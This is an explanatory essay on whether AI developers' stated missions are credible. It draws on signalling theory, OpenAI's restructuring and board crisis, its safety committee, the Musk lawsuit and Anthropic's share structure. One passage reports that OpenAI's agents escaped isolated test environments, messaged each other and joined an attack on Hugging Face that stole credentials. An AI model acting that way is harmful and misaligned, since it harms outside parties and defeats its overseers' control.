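# Judging whether an AI developer's stated mission can be believed: staff, governance and business model as evidence

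## What a company mission claims and what counts as evidence for it

Most companies that build advanced artificial intelligence say their work should benefit humanity. They also compete for customers, researchers and investors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A developer's stated mission is the public purpose it gives in its charter, legal filings or public statements. Employees, customers, regulators and investors all make decisions that depend partly on whether they believe it.

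### Five developers and their missions

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It now consists of a nonprofit foundation that governs a for-profit company. On its website, OpenAI gives its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". People define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

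Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Before its listing, the company filed an S-1, the disclosure document US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Elsewhere, Anthropic describes the mission more briefly as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI".

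Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Google formed it by combining DeepMind, which started in 2010, and Google Brain, which started in 2011. Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* states its mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says he believes in "building personal superintelligence for everyone" (Fox Business, *Zuckerberg wants to give everyone their own personal superintelligence*). By August 2026 he was describing an assistant that works "24/7 on your behalf" (Osmonbekov, 2026) and helps its owner sleep, lift weights and bake.

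Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023 to build an AI he called "truth seeking". His rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted Musk describing the joint mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe".

Some of these missions are easier to test than others. Meta's is close to a product plan, so in ten years we can check whether people have the assistant. OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they will benefit humanity but don't say how to measure the benefit. The OpenAI Charter does make one fairly exact promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But OpenAI decides whether a rival fits the description, and the Charter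 leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

A company can also change its mission statement. OpenAI changed its statement six times over nine annual tax filings, and the 2025 version doesn't mention safety (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's wording has changed less. In its 2021 incorporation papers, the company promised AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and it later added the long-term benefit of humanity. These edits don't prove that anyone's intentions changed, but they do show that a company's behaviour depends little on the wording of its mission statement.

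### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

Calling a developer "trustworthy" conflates three questions: whether its leaders are sincere about the mission, whether the organisation can keep to it under pressure, and whether pursuing it would be safe.

Whether a company's mission is sincere depends on the motives of a few people, who may leave or change their minds. Journalists and employees argue about this question most, but answering it resolves less than they tend to assume.

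Whether a company keeps to its mission under pressure depends on money, law and competition. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, says the real test comes when "the question of public benefit becomes costly". Her example is refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models much more guarded over the years, and they now compete with open Chinese models that will probably answer whatever a user asks. A chief executive might reluctantly loosen the guardrails to keep customers whose payments also fund the safety research.

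Whether the mission is safe is a separate question. In its Charter, OpenAI warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" but also commits itself to being on the cutting edge of AI capabilities. Someone who believed all of this would therefore join the race. Anthropic is in a similar position. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI systems to build better AI systems, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

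The usual defence is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so careful people should be among the leaders. Whether that defence works depends on how much an extra competitor speeds everyone up, and on whether a careful company would spend its lead on precautions. Good intentions do not help with either point. Kreps adds that people in the "Silicon Valley bubble" really believe their work is for the good of humanity, and may therefore never ask how to measure that good.

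A sincere developer can still give way under pressure, or do harm while keeping its promise. A cynical developer may behave well for years if the law or its customers make that profitable.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and commitment devices

An insincere developer would publish much the same mission statement as a sincere one. Economists call a statement like this cheap talk. A speaker can make it just as easily without meaning it, so a listener learns little from it. Henderson gives the example of clothes, which can't show who is wealthy if everyone wears the same outfit. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* describes the general problem that weak actors have a reason to pretend to be strong.

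The economist Michael Spence worked out an answer in 1973, in a model of the job market. In the model, employers cannot see ability, but they can see schooling, which teaches nothing useful. They pay a wage of 1 to workers they believe are ordinary and 2 to workers they believe are able. A year of schooling costs an ordinary worker 1 in money and effort, and an able worker half that. Employers pay the higher wage to anyone with at least *y* years of schooling.

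An ordinary worker gains 1 by qualifying and pays *y*, where *y* is the number of years of schooling required, so he stays away if *y* is more than 1. An able worker gains the same 1 but pays *y*/2, so she enrols if *y* is less than 2. Any requirement between one and two years therefore separates the two types, and employers are right to read schooling as a sign of ability. If the requirement is half a year, everybody enrols and the diploma carries no information, while at three years nobody enrols.

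Applied to developers, the condition is:

> cost to a sincere developer < benefit of being believed < cost to an insincere developer

Giving up revenue is evidence that a company is sincere only if a company that was pretending would lose more by it overall. For an AI developer, that difference comes mostly from what its leaders value. Two companies that each delay a product by six months may lose the same revenue and both gain in reputation, but the sincere one also gets something it wanted (fewer people exposed to an unsafe model).

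A signal can therefore fail in two ways. First, if large customers, regulators or investors reward a reputation for safety enough, insincere companies will also act to earn it, and the act will no longer distinguish them from sincere ones. Second, a company may gain as much from the act as it gives up. The cognitive scientist Marcus raises this possibility in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, discussing Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as too dangerous. Marcus observes that the company's valuation then rose sharply, and that two months later Anthropic added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who would pay. This sequence is also consistent with honest caution, because guardrails take time to build. But any estimate of how much Anthropic sacrificed by delaying has to subtract what it gained.

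A commitment device makes a promise hard or expensive to break later. It can hold an insincere company to its word as firmly as a sincere one, so it is mainly evidence of whether a company can keep to its mission. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without shares that elects most of the board, is an attempt at one. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival is hardly a commitment device, because the Charter attaches no penalty to breaking it. Any such device is worth little if the company that made the promise can undo it alone.

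Pledges to give money away are hard to judge as evidence because they cost nothing until the money is given. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and that its founders say they will give away 80% of their wealth. If the founders do so, that will be decent evidence that getting rich was not their main aim, but much weaker evidence of how they would treat a model that was both dangerous and profitable.

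### Four kinds of cost, and a quarrel at OpenAI

The best-known attempt to apply this theory to AI is *Decoding Intentions*, by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023). They wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and mainly for policymakers who worry about miscalculation between states. In the summary by CSET, costly signals are statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price on backing down. That is broader than Spence's idea and takes in much of what the previous paragraphs called commitment devices. The brief describes four mechanisms:

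- Tying hands means making a commitment before an audience that will notice a breach. A developer might publicly promise to test and evaluate its models.
- Sunk costs are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as a large investment in facilities for testing AI systems.
- Installment costs fall in the future. Continued verification of AI systems is an example, since the sender has to go on paying for it.
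- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can earn them back depending on what it does next. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect. Such a model may later prove easier to repair and to sell.

The vocabulary of costly signals comes from the study of war and diplomacy. The political science paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the observation that wars can break out when no credible signal is available. The vocabulary is harder to apply to companies than to states. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, and that not every signal is intentional.

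One of the brief's three case studies dealt with the release of language models. Imbrie and colleagues credited Anthropic with holding back Claude until another company had released a comparable product, and counted the delay as an installment cost. They contrasted it with the release of ChatGPT, which in their view had apparently set off frantic corner-cutting elsewhere. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about the brief to Helen Toner, a co-author who was then on OpenAI's board. He told colleagues that it was dangerous to the company while a US regulator was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended it as academic work. The disagreement added to the strain on the board, which dismissed Altman that same month and took him back within days. Toner then lost her seat.

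The Anthropic example is weaker than the brief suggested. A delay is expensive only if the product was ready and customers would have paid for it, and outsiders could not tell whether either was true. The quarrel is perhaps better evidence, though about OpenAI. It showed that one of its directors was willing to criticise the company in print, and that the chief executive saw this as a threat.

### How far a piece of evidence should move belief

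Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The new odds that a company is sincere equal the old odds multiplied by the share of sincere companies that would do what the company did, divided by the share of insincere companies that would do the same. The new odds can then be converted back into a probability. The percentages here are invented, and the starting odds are even.

| What an observer sees | Sincere companies | Insincere companies | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
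| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A mission statement | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| No mission statement | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| One costly act | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| No costly act | 40% | 70% | 0.57 | 36% |
| Two independent costly acts | 36% | 9% | 4 | 80% |
| Two costly acts with one cause | 54% | 24% | 2.25 | 69% |

For a reader who starts out 50% confident that a company is sincere, a mission statement changes that confidence by about one percentage point. The lack of one would be more informative, because almost every company has one. If the company makes a sacrifice that sincere companies are twice as likely to make as insincere ones, confidence rises to 67%. A second, independent sacrifice that is equally strong evidence raises it to 80%.

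The last row shows how easily people overcount evidence. Suppose a developer publishes testing rules and hires outside assessors, both because one large customer insisted. Once we know about the first act, we would expect the second from 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones, so belief in the developer's sincerity reaches only 69%. This case is common because developers tend to announce good deeds in batches.

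Nobody has measured the real percentages, and people forget to fill in the insincere column, which is the share of purely commercial companies that would have done the same thing in the same position. The initial estimate also matters. Two independent acts take a sceptic from 20% to 50% and an admirer from 80% to 94%, so two people can agree about all the evidence and still reach very different conclusions.

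### Income, shares and legal form

A developer's sources of income show whom it depends on. The main sources are subscriptions from individuals, fees from businesses that build on the models, advertising, and money from investors. Meta depends on advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. Zuckerberg's 6,542-word essay on AI of August 2026 never uses the word "advertising", as PPC Land noticed. Anthropic earns its money largely from businesses, and MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* stresses that the company is not building an advertising network. OpenAI began with subscriptions and has since added other sources of income. In October 2025, when OpenAI was taking in roughly $13 billion a year, CSET connected the company's move towards advertising and shopping with its spending commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

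Anthropic's spending commitments put pressure on it to keep growing. Mowshowitz puts its promised spending on computing at roughly $800 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue. The company is in no immediate danger, since it has $131 billion in hand and is profitable by his reckoning.

Employees have money at stake too, mostly in shares that vest, meaning that the employee comes to own them gradually, often over about four years, and gives up the remainder by leaving early. A resignation over safety can therefore be a costly signal, since the loss is easier to bear for someone who really thinks the company is dangerous. Staying is harder to interpret, because an employee might stay out of belief in the mission or to keep the shares. After a stock market listing, employees can sell some of their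 shares, and those who have cash can better afford to give up shares that have not vested. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026) in *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite*.

An S-1 deserves somewhat more weight than a web page, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in it. But fear of lawsuits also leads companies to list every danger they can think of, so a warning about human extinction is weaker evidence than it sounds. An admission that the mission will reduce profits would be stronger evidence, because it might lower the share price. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

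Anthropic and the for-profit part of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public purpose written into its certificate of incorporation. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that when Musk offered to buy Twitter in 2022, directors of an ordinary company would have had to accept such a high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner, while directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. Few publicly traded companies take this form, and two that do, the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than the AI developers.

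The law requires directors to balance these interests but does not specify how much weight to give the public purpose. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, but the people the mission is meant to benefit cannot. Shareholders are less likely than those beneficiaries to object when a company puts profit first. Nevada also lets the state's attorney general sue a company that drifts from its mission, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety.

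A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI adopted the status in Nevada in April 2023 and ended it in May 2024 without announcing it. A year later, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, xAI was still describing itself as a benefit corporation.

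## OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation

xAI ended its benefit corporation status by amending its own charter. OpenAI couldn't change its form so quietly, because it began as a charity, and a state attorney general can sue when a charity's directors use its assets for something else. OpenAI negotiated for about a year with the attorneys general of Delaware, its legal home, and California, where it has its headquarters, before it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. To win their consent it gave undertakings about how it would govern itself.

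### The legal structure in four stages

The founders incorporated OpenAI in Delaware in December 2015. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, quotes their certificate of incorporation, which states that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person" and that none of its income or assets may go to a director or any other private person. A nonprofit can pay salaries, but it has no shareholders, so nobody could earn a return by investing in it. Altman still defended this structure in 2017, telling an interviewer that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

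The certificate was looser about the mission itself. OpenAI was to open source its technology "for the public benefit when applicable", and the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita points out that the board decides when it is applicable. As a rule, only the directors and the attorney general, not donors or the public, can sue to enforce a nonprofit's purpose.

OpenAI declared in its 2018 Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit, and normally that person can go to court over a breach. In OpenAI's case, Delaware's attorney general has to go to court instead. She represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Latsonas doubts that such a broad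 duty can bind anyone.

Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) recounts that by then the founders had concluded they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. OpenAI set one up in 2019 under the nonprofit's control. Altman said it would draw on "some of the benefits of capitalism—but not too much". Investors could earn at most a hundred times what they put in, so $10 million could return up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. This generous cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, but the founders had that case in mind, since a company that built AGI first might capture a large part of the world's income. OpenAI also advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

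In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have received shares in exchange and used them to fund separate charitable projects. OpenAI dropped this part of the plan in May 2025, after objections, listed by the Future of Life Institute, and pressure from both attorneys general. The version the attorneys general accepted in October kept the nonprofit in control and removed the cap on returns.

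| Stage | Who could enforce the mission | What investors could earn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 nonprofit | Its directors and the attorney general | Nothing |
| 2018 Charter | The same; the Charter added no penalty | Nothing |
| 2019 capped-profit subsidiary | The same; the nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary | Up to 100 times their investment |
| 2025 public benefit corporation | The nonprofit's directors, two attorneys general with written undertakings, and large shareholders | No limit |

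OpenAI's tax filings used to describe its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI later removed "safely" and the phrase about financial return together. The removal of the financial phrase is more revealing, because it matches a real change in what investors can earn. Critics focused on the removal of "safely", which probably matters less than it looks. The legally binding mission is in the certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI promised California it would leave unchanged, and Delaware's attorney general describes that mission as including "safe development and distribution".

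### The board dismisses Altman, November 2023

The nonprofit's directors used their strongest power on November 17, 2023, when they dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. No shareholder could overrule them. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

The staff forced the reversal when nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had assured all of them of jobs. Many also had money at stake that week, because OpenAI was arranging for outside investors to buy employees' shares. After the dismissal, investors began to pull out of such purchases and considered valuing the shares at zero, according to the Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift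 in AI Corporate Governance* (2025). After Altman returned, the sale closed in February 2024 at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

The letter is poor evidence that the staff chose money over the mission. An employee who cared only about money would have signed, but so might one who cared about the mission and thought that the board, which had explained very little, was wrecking the organisation best placed to pursue it. Microsoft's offer also meant that nobody risked unemployment by signing. Because both kinds of employee had good reason to sign, we can infer little from the nearly unanimous signatures about how many there were of each.

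The letter is much better evidence about power. The directors could have held out and kept full legal control of a company whose staff had moved to Microsoft, which had no charitable purpose and no profit cap. Even a director who cared only about safety might have given in.

Tallarita, writing a few months later, attributed the dismissal to safety concerns, but *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review found it was caused by a breakdown in trust. If the review is right, the staff never had to choose between a dangerous product and their shares. The crisis was still a fair test of nonprofit control, and I count it as a failure because a board that can't uphold its dismissal of a chief executive will struggle to enforce anything else against him.

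Employees have plenty of power to hold a company to its mission, but they use it together only when doing so also serves their other interests. Several of OpenAI's safety researchers left in 2024, but they left a few at a time, and the company could continue without them.

### The settlement of October 2025

After the reorganisation, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation controls the company through separate Class N shares rather than through its 26% stake. The Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main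 assets or create other shares that vote on directors.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the undertakings in their most exact form:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. It can demand precautions and stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
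- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction of its Class N rights.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior people must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

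The rule on safety is much stricter than ordinary benefit corporation law, under which courts rarely question how directors balance competing interests. How much the rule covers depends on what counts as a safety question, which OpenAI has not publicly defined. Putting advertising in ChatGPT, for instance, would presumably count as ordinary business, so the directors could weigh profit as usual.

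California can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The agreement therefore binds OpenAI, at least for as long as the attorney general wants to enforce it. However, the notice period gives the state time to object but no power to veto. The foundation's directors may also give up the Class N shares, which would end their control.

Most of those directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did, but that for directors with seats on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also holds most of its wealth in OpenAI stock, so its endowment may shrink if the committee stops an important release.

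Delaware required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. He and Kolter appear to bring the number of such directors to two.

The foundation also pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and for technical work to make society resilient to AI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who opposed the restructuring, has checked how fast the foundation is spending the money. In March 2026 the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. At $1 billion a year, the pledge would take 25 years to fulfill, while Altman expects to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. The foundation's stake was by then worth close to $200 billion, so the 5%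 payout rule for private foundations, if it applied, would require about $10 billion a year. The pledge shouldn't count for much until the spending speeds up, though a new foundation may reasonably start slowly, particularly one that hired its first full-time staff only in March.

### The safety committee in practice

When OpenAI announced the settlement, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). His criticism doesn't quite fit the events of November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors tried to impose their will on the business and failed.

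Better evidence came in May 2026, when Kolter testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that nobody in the company had pushed back. So the committee does have some effect on releases, but Kolter's account doesn't specify which models were late, by how much or why. A fortnight's delay to a minor model would have mattered little to OpenAI, and the committee may have met no resistance because it asked for little.

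That same month, OpenAI's own AI agents found ways to reach the internet and pass messages to each other from supposedly isolated test environments. In late June staff connected suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". In July around 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and stole internal credentials. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

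Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this. That rating goes further than the evidence supports, because the rule governs what directors consider, not whether they succeed, and directors who considered only the mission could also have missed the warnings. It is still unknown whether anyone told the committee before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

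The campaign's complaint about resources is stronger. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization", even though it has the power to stop a release.

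### What Musk's lawsuit left undecided

Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million over several years and left its board in 2018 after the other founders refused to let him control it. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission and profiting from doing so. If he had won, the court could have ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the foundation. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit business dismantled.

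On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year limit had passed. The jurors did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and dismissed the case.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, or whether such a trust existed. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations were unconditional. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also didn't need to consider whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival business. Both sides have since overstated the result. OpenAI's lead lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a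 competitor", but the jury wasn't asked to decide that. According to The Decoder (2026), Musk announced an appeal and wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, but the jury didn't find that they had stolen it.

### The argument for outside enforcement

Tallarita used Musk's suit to argue that a company's social purpose is credible only if outsiders have both the power to enforce it and a strong reason to do so. A detailed contract can't replace such outsiders, because its drafters could forbid particular transactions but couldn't specify which chief executive to hire, when to fire her or how to balance money against safety in a situation nobody has foreseen. The board has to keep its discretion over these decisions, so the mission depends on the character of the directors, which outsiders can't see and which changes whenever a director is replaced.

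Businesses already solve a similar problem for shareholders, who can sue or sell their shares and who lose money if they don't pay attention. Tallarita wants AI developers to invent something comparable for safety, and to publish as much about themselves as listed companies do. He admits the problem may have no solution.

Musk had the money and motive to sue, but an enforcer like him may have interests other than the mission. He runs a competing developer, so a victory that crippled OpenAI would have benefited him whether or not it made AI safer. Still, without the suit, the public would not have Kolter's useful testimony about the delayed models.

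The attorneys general have no rival product to sell, but Tallarita describes them as too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. The California agreement partly addresses this by letting the attorney general hire experts at the foundation's expense to review major transactions, but not to judge whether a model is safe to release.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. They argue that this can happen even when shareholders aren't greedy. In an invented example, a woman owns 100 shares in a company that behaves well. A bidder who plans to run it in a more harmful but more profitable way offers $10 a share above the market price, so she would gain $1,000 by selling. She would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm if the decision were hers alone. But the chance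 that her 100 shares decide the outcome is perhaps one in 100,000, so refusing is worth only about five cents to her. She therefore sells, as do thousands of other shareholders who also care about the harm.

Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and adopt the harmful strategy before a bidder can. Many also believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen without any bidder. Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder could guard against this drift with special voting shares or a board like that of a charitable foundation.

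No bidder can take over OpenAI by buying ordinary shares, because the foundation appoints the directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this protects the mission from outside bidders, but that the pressure in an AI company comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own large stakes and can also halt the business by withdrawing. Microsoft was one in 2023, when it supplied the computers OpenAI ran on and much of its money. Altman once told an interviewer that without Microsoft's servers OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed.

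The chapter suggests paying employees partly in shares that depend on meeting safety goals, or borrowing from investors who agree to forgo repayment if the company keeps to its mission. Both are difficult because somebody has to measure safety, a danger may appear long after a three-year bonus has been paid, and few investors want to lend on such terms. The theory also predicts that companies with honest founders will drift, so drift at OpenAI wouldn't prove that Altman or anyone else had lied in 2015.

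### The case for raising the money

OpenAI responds that a developer without enough capital has no influence over how AGI turns out. At the trial, its lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. The funding figures support the argument that donations would not have been enough. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, more than 340 times what Musk, an important early donor, gave. OpenAI has since committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars, more than any charity could raise in donations.

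That explains why OpenAI needed investors, but not why it had to remove the cap on their returns. Microsoft invested its $13 billion while the cap was in place. Altman told employees in 2025 that the cap had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but no longer did now that the field had many strong companies. His argument is reasonable, because if OpenAI will never capture most of the value of AGI, a cap of a hundred times their investment would seldom bind, and it makes the shares harder to sell. But in that case, keeping it would also have cost investors very little. The cap protected the public only if OpenAI became overwhelmingly powerful, and that protection is now gone.

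The argument for raising capital also assumes that OpenAI has to build AGI itself. Its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and OpenAI has long said that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve this. The argument will convince people who think OpenAI makes the race to AGI safer by leading it, but not those who think it mostly speeds up the race and that each new round of funding adds to the problem.

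### The share listing

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had filed a confidential S-1, which lets the regulator review a planned listing before the public sees the document. It said it had not decided when to list and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Three weeks later, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation, compared with $852 billion at the time.

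In September Altman gave a different reason for the delay. He ruled out a listing in 2026 and, citing recent events in AI safety, called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Both reasons may be true, but the delay is weak evidence that OpenAI puts safety first, because the company could keep raising money privately. By early November it had reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

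Investors were also less eager than OpenAI had hoped. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December 1 it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will remain in force after the listing, which outsiders can't check while the S-1 stays confidential.

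## Anthropic's trust, founder votes and safety policy

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026, while OpenAI's is still confidential, so outsiders can see in some detail who controls Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders control the election of the other three and most other shareholder votes. This arrangement protects the mission well against investors who want quicker profits, but much less against founders who want to move faster.

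### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which Lichtenberg (2026) calls an "alphabet soup" in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and earlier shareholders, including the founders | 49.9% of the vote on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
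| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the co-founders' joint company | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the three board seats that the trust does not fill, however many Class A shares Anthropic sells later. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote it, so four people can outvote all the other shareholders. If the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as Class A. It disappears once the number of founders in Founder LLC has stayed below three for 90 days.

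The founders' voting power far exceeds their financial stake. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and together they own about a tenth of the company. If they held only ordinary shares, they would lose most of their influence by keeping their promise to give away 80% of their wealth. With the Class F share, as Lichtenberg points out, they could give away 98% of their shares and still keep their influence. This makes the promise easier to keep but weaker evidence of sacrifice.

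After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owned 13.4%, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Their Class N shares don't let them vote out a director for being too cautious. Several of Anthropic's shareholders also supply it with chips or computing capacity, and their contracts give them rights that their shares don't. Zinner cautions that nobody has shown that a supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. But Microsoft's part in the 2023 OpenAI crisis shows how much influence a supplier can have without a board seat.

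The founders had no such majority before the listing. Common shareholders elected two directors, investors with preferred shares elected one, and the trust elected four, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The listing therefore shifted power from investors to founders and left the trust with its four seats.

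### The trustees and the directors they chose

The trust has five seats and had filled four by the time of the S-1. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, followed in October.

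The vacant seat had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees may not own Anthropic shares, so that money doesn't affect their judgement, but the prospect of a senior job at the company could also affect it. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company. Still, Anthropic would lose little by requiring trustees to wait a few years before working for it.

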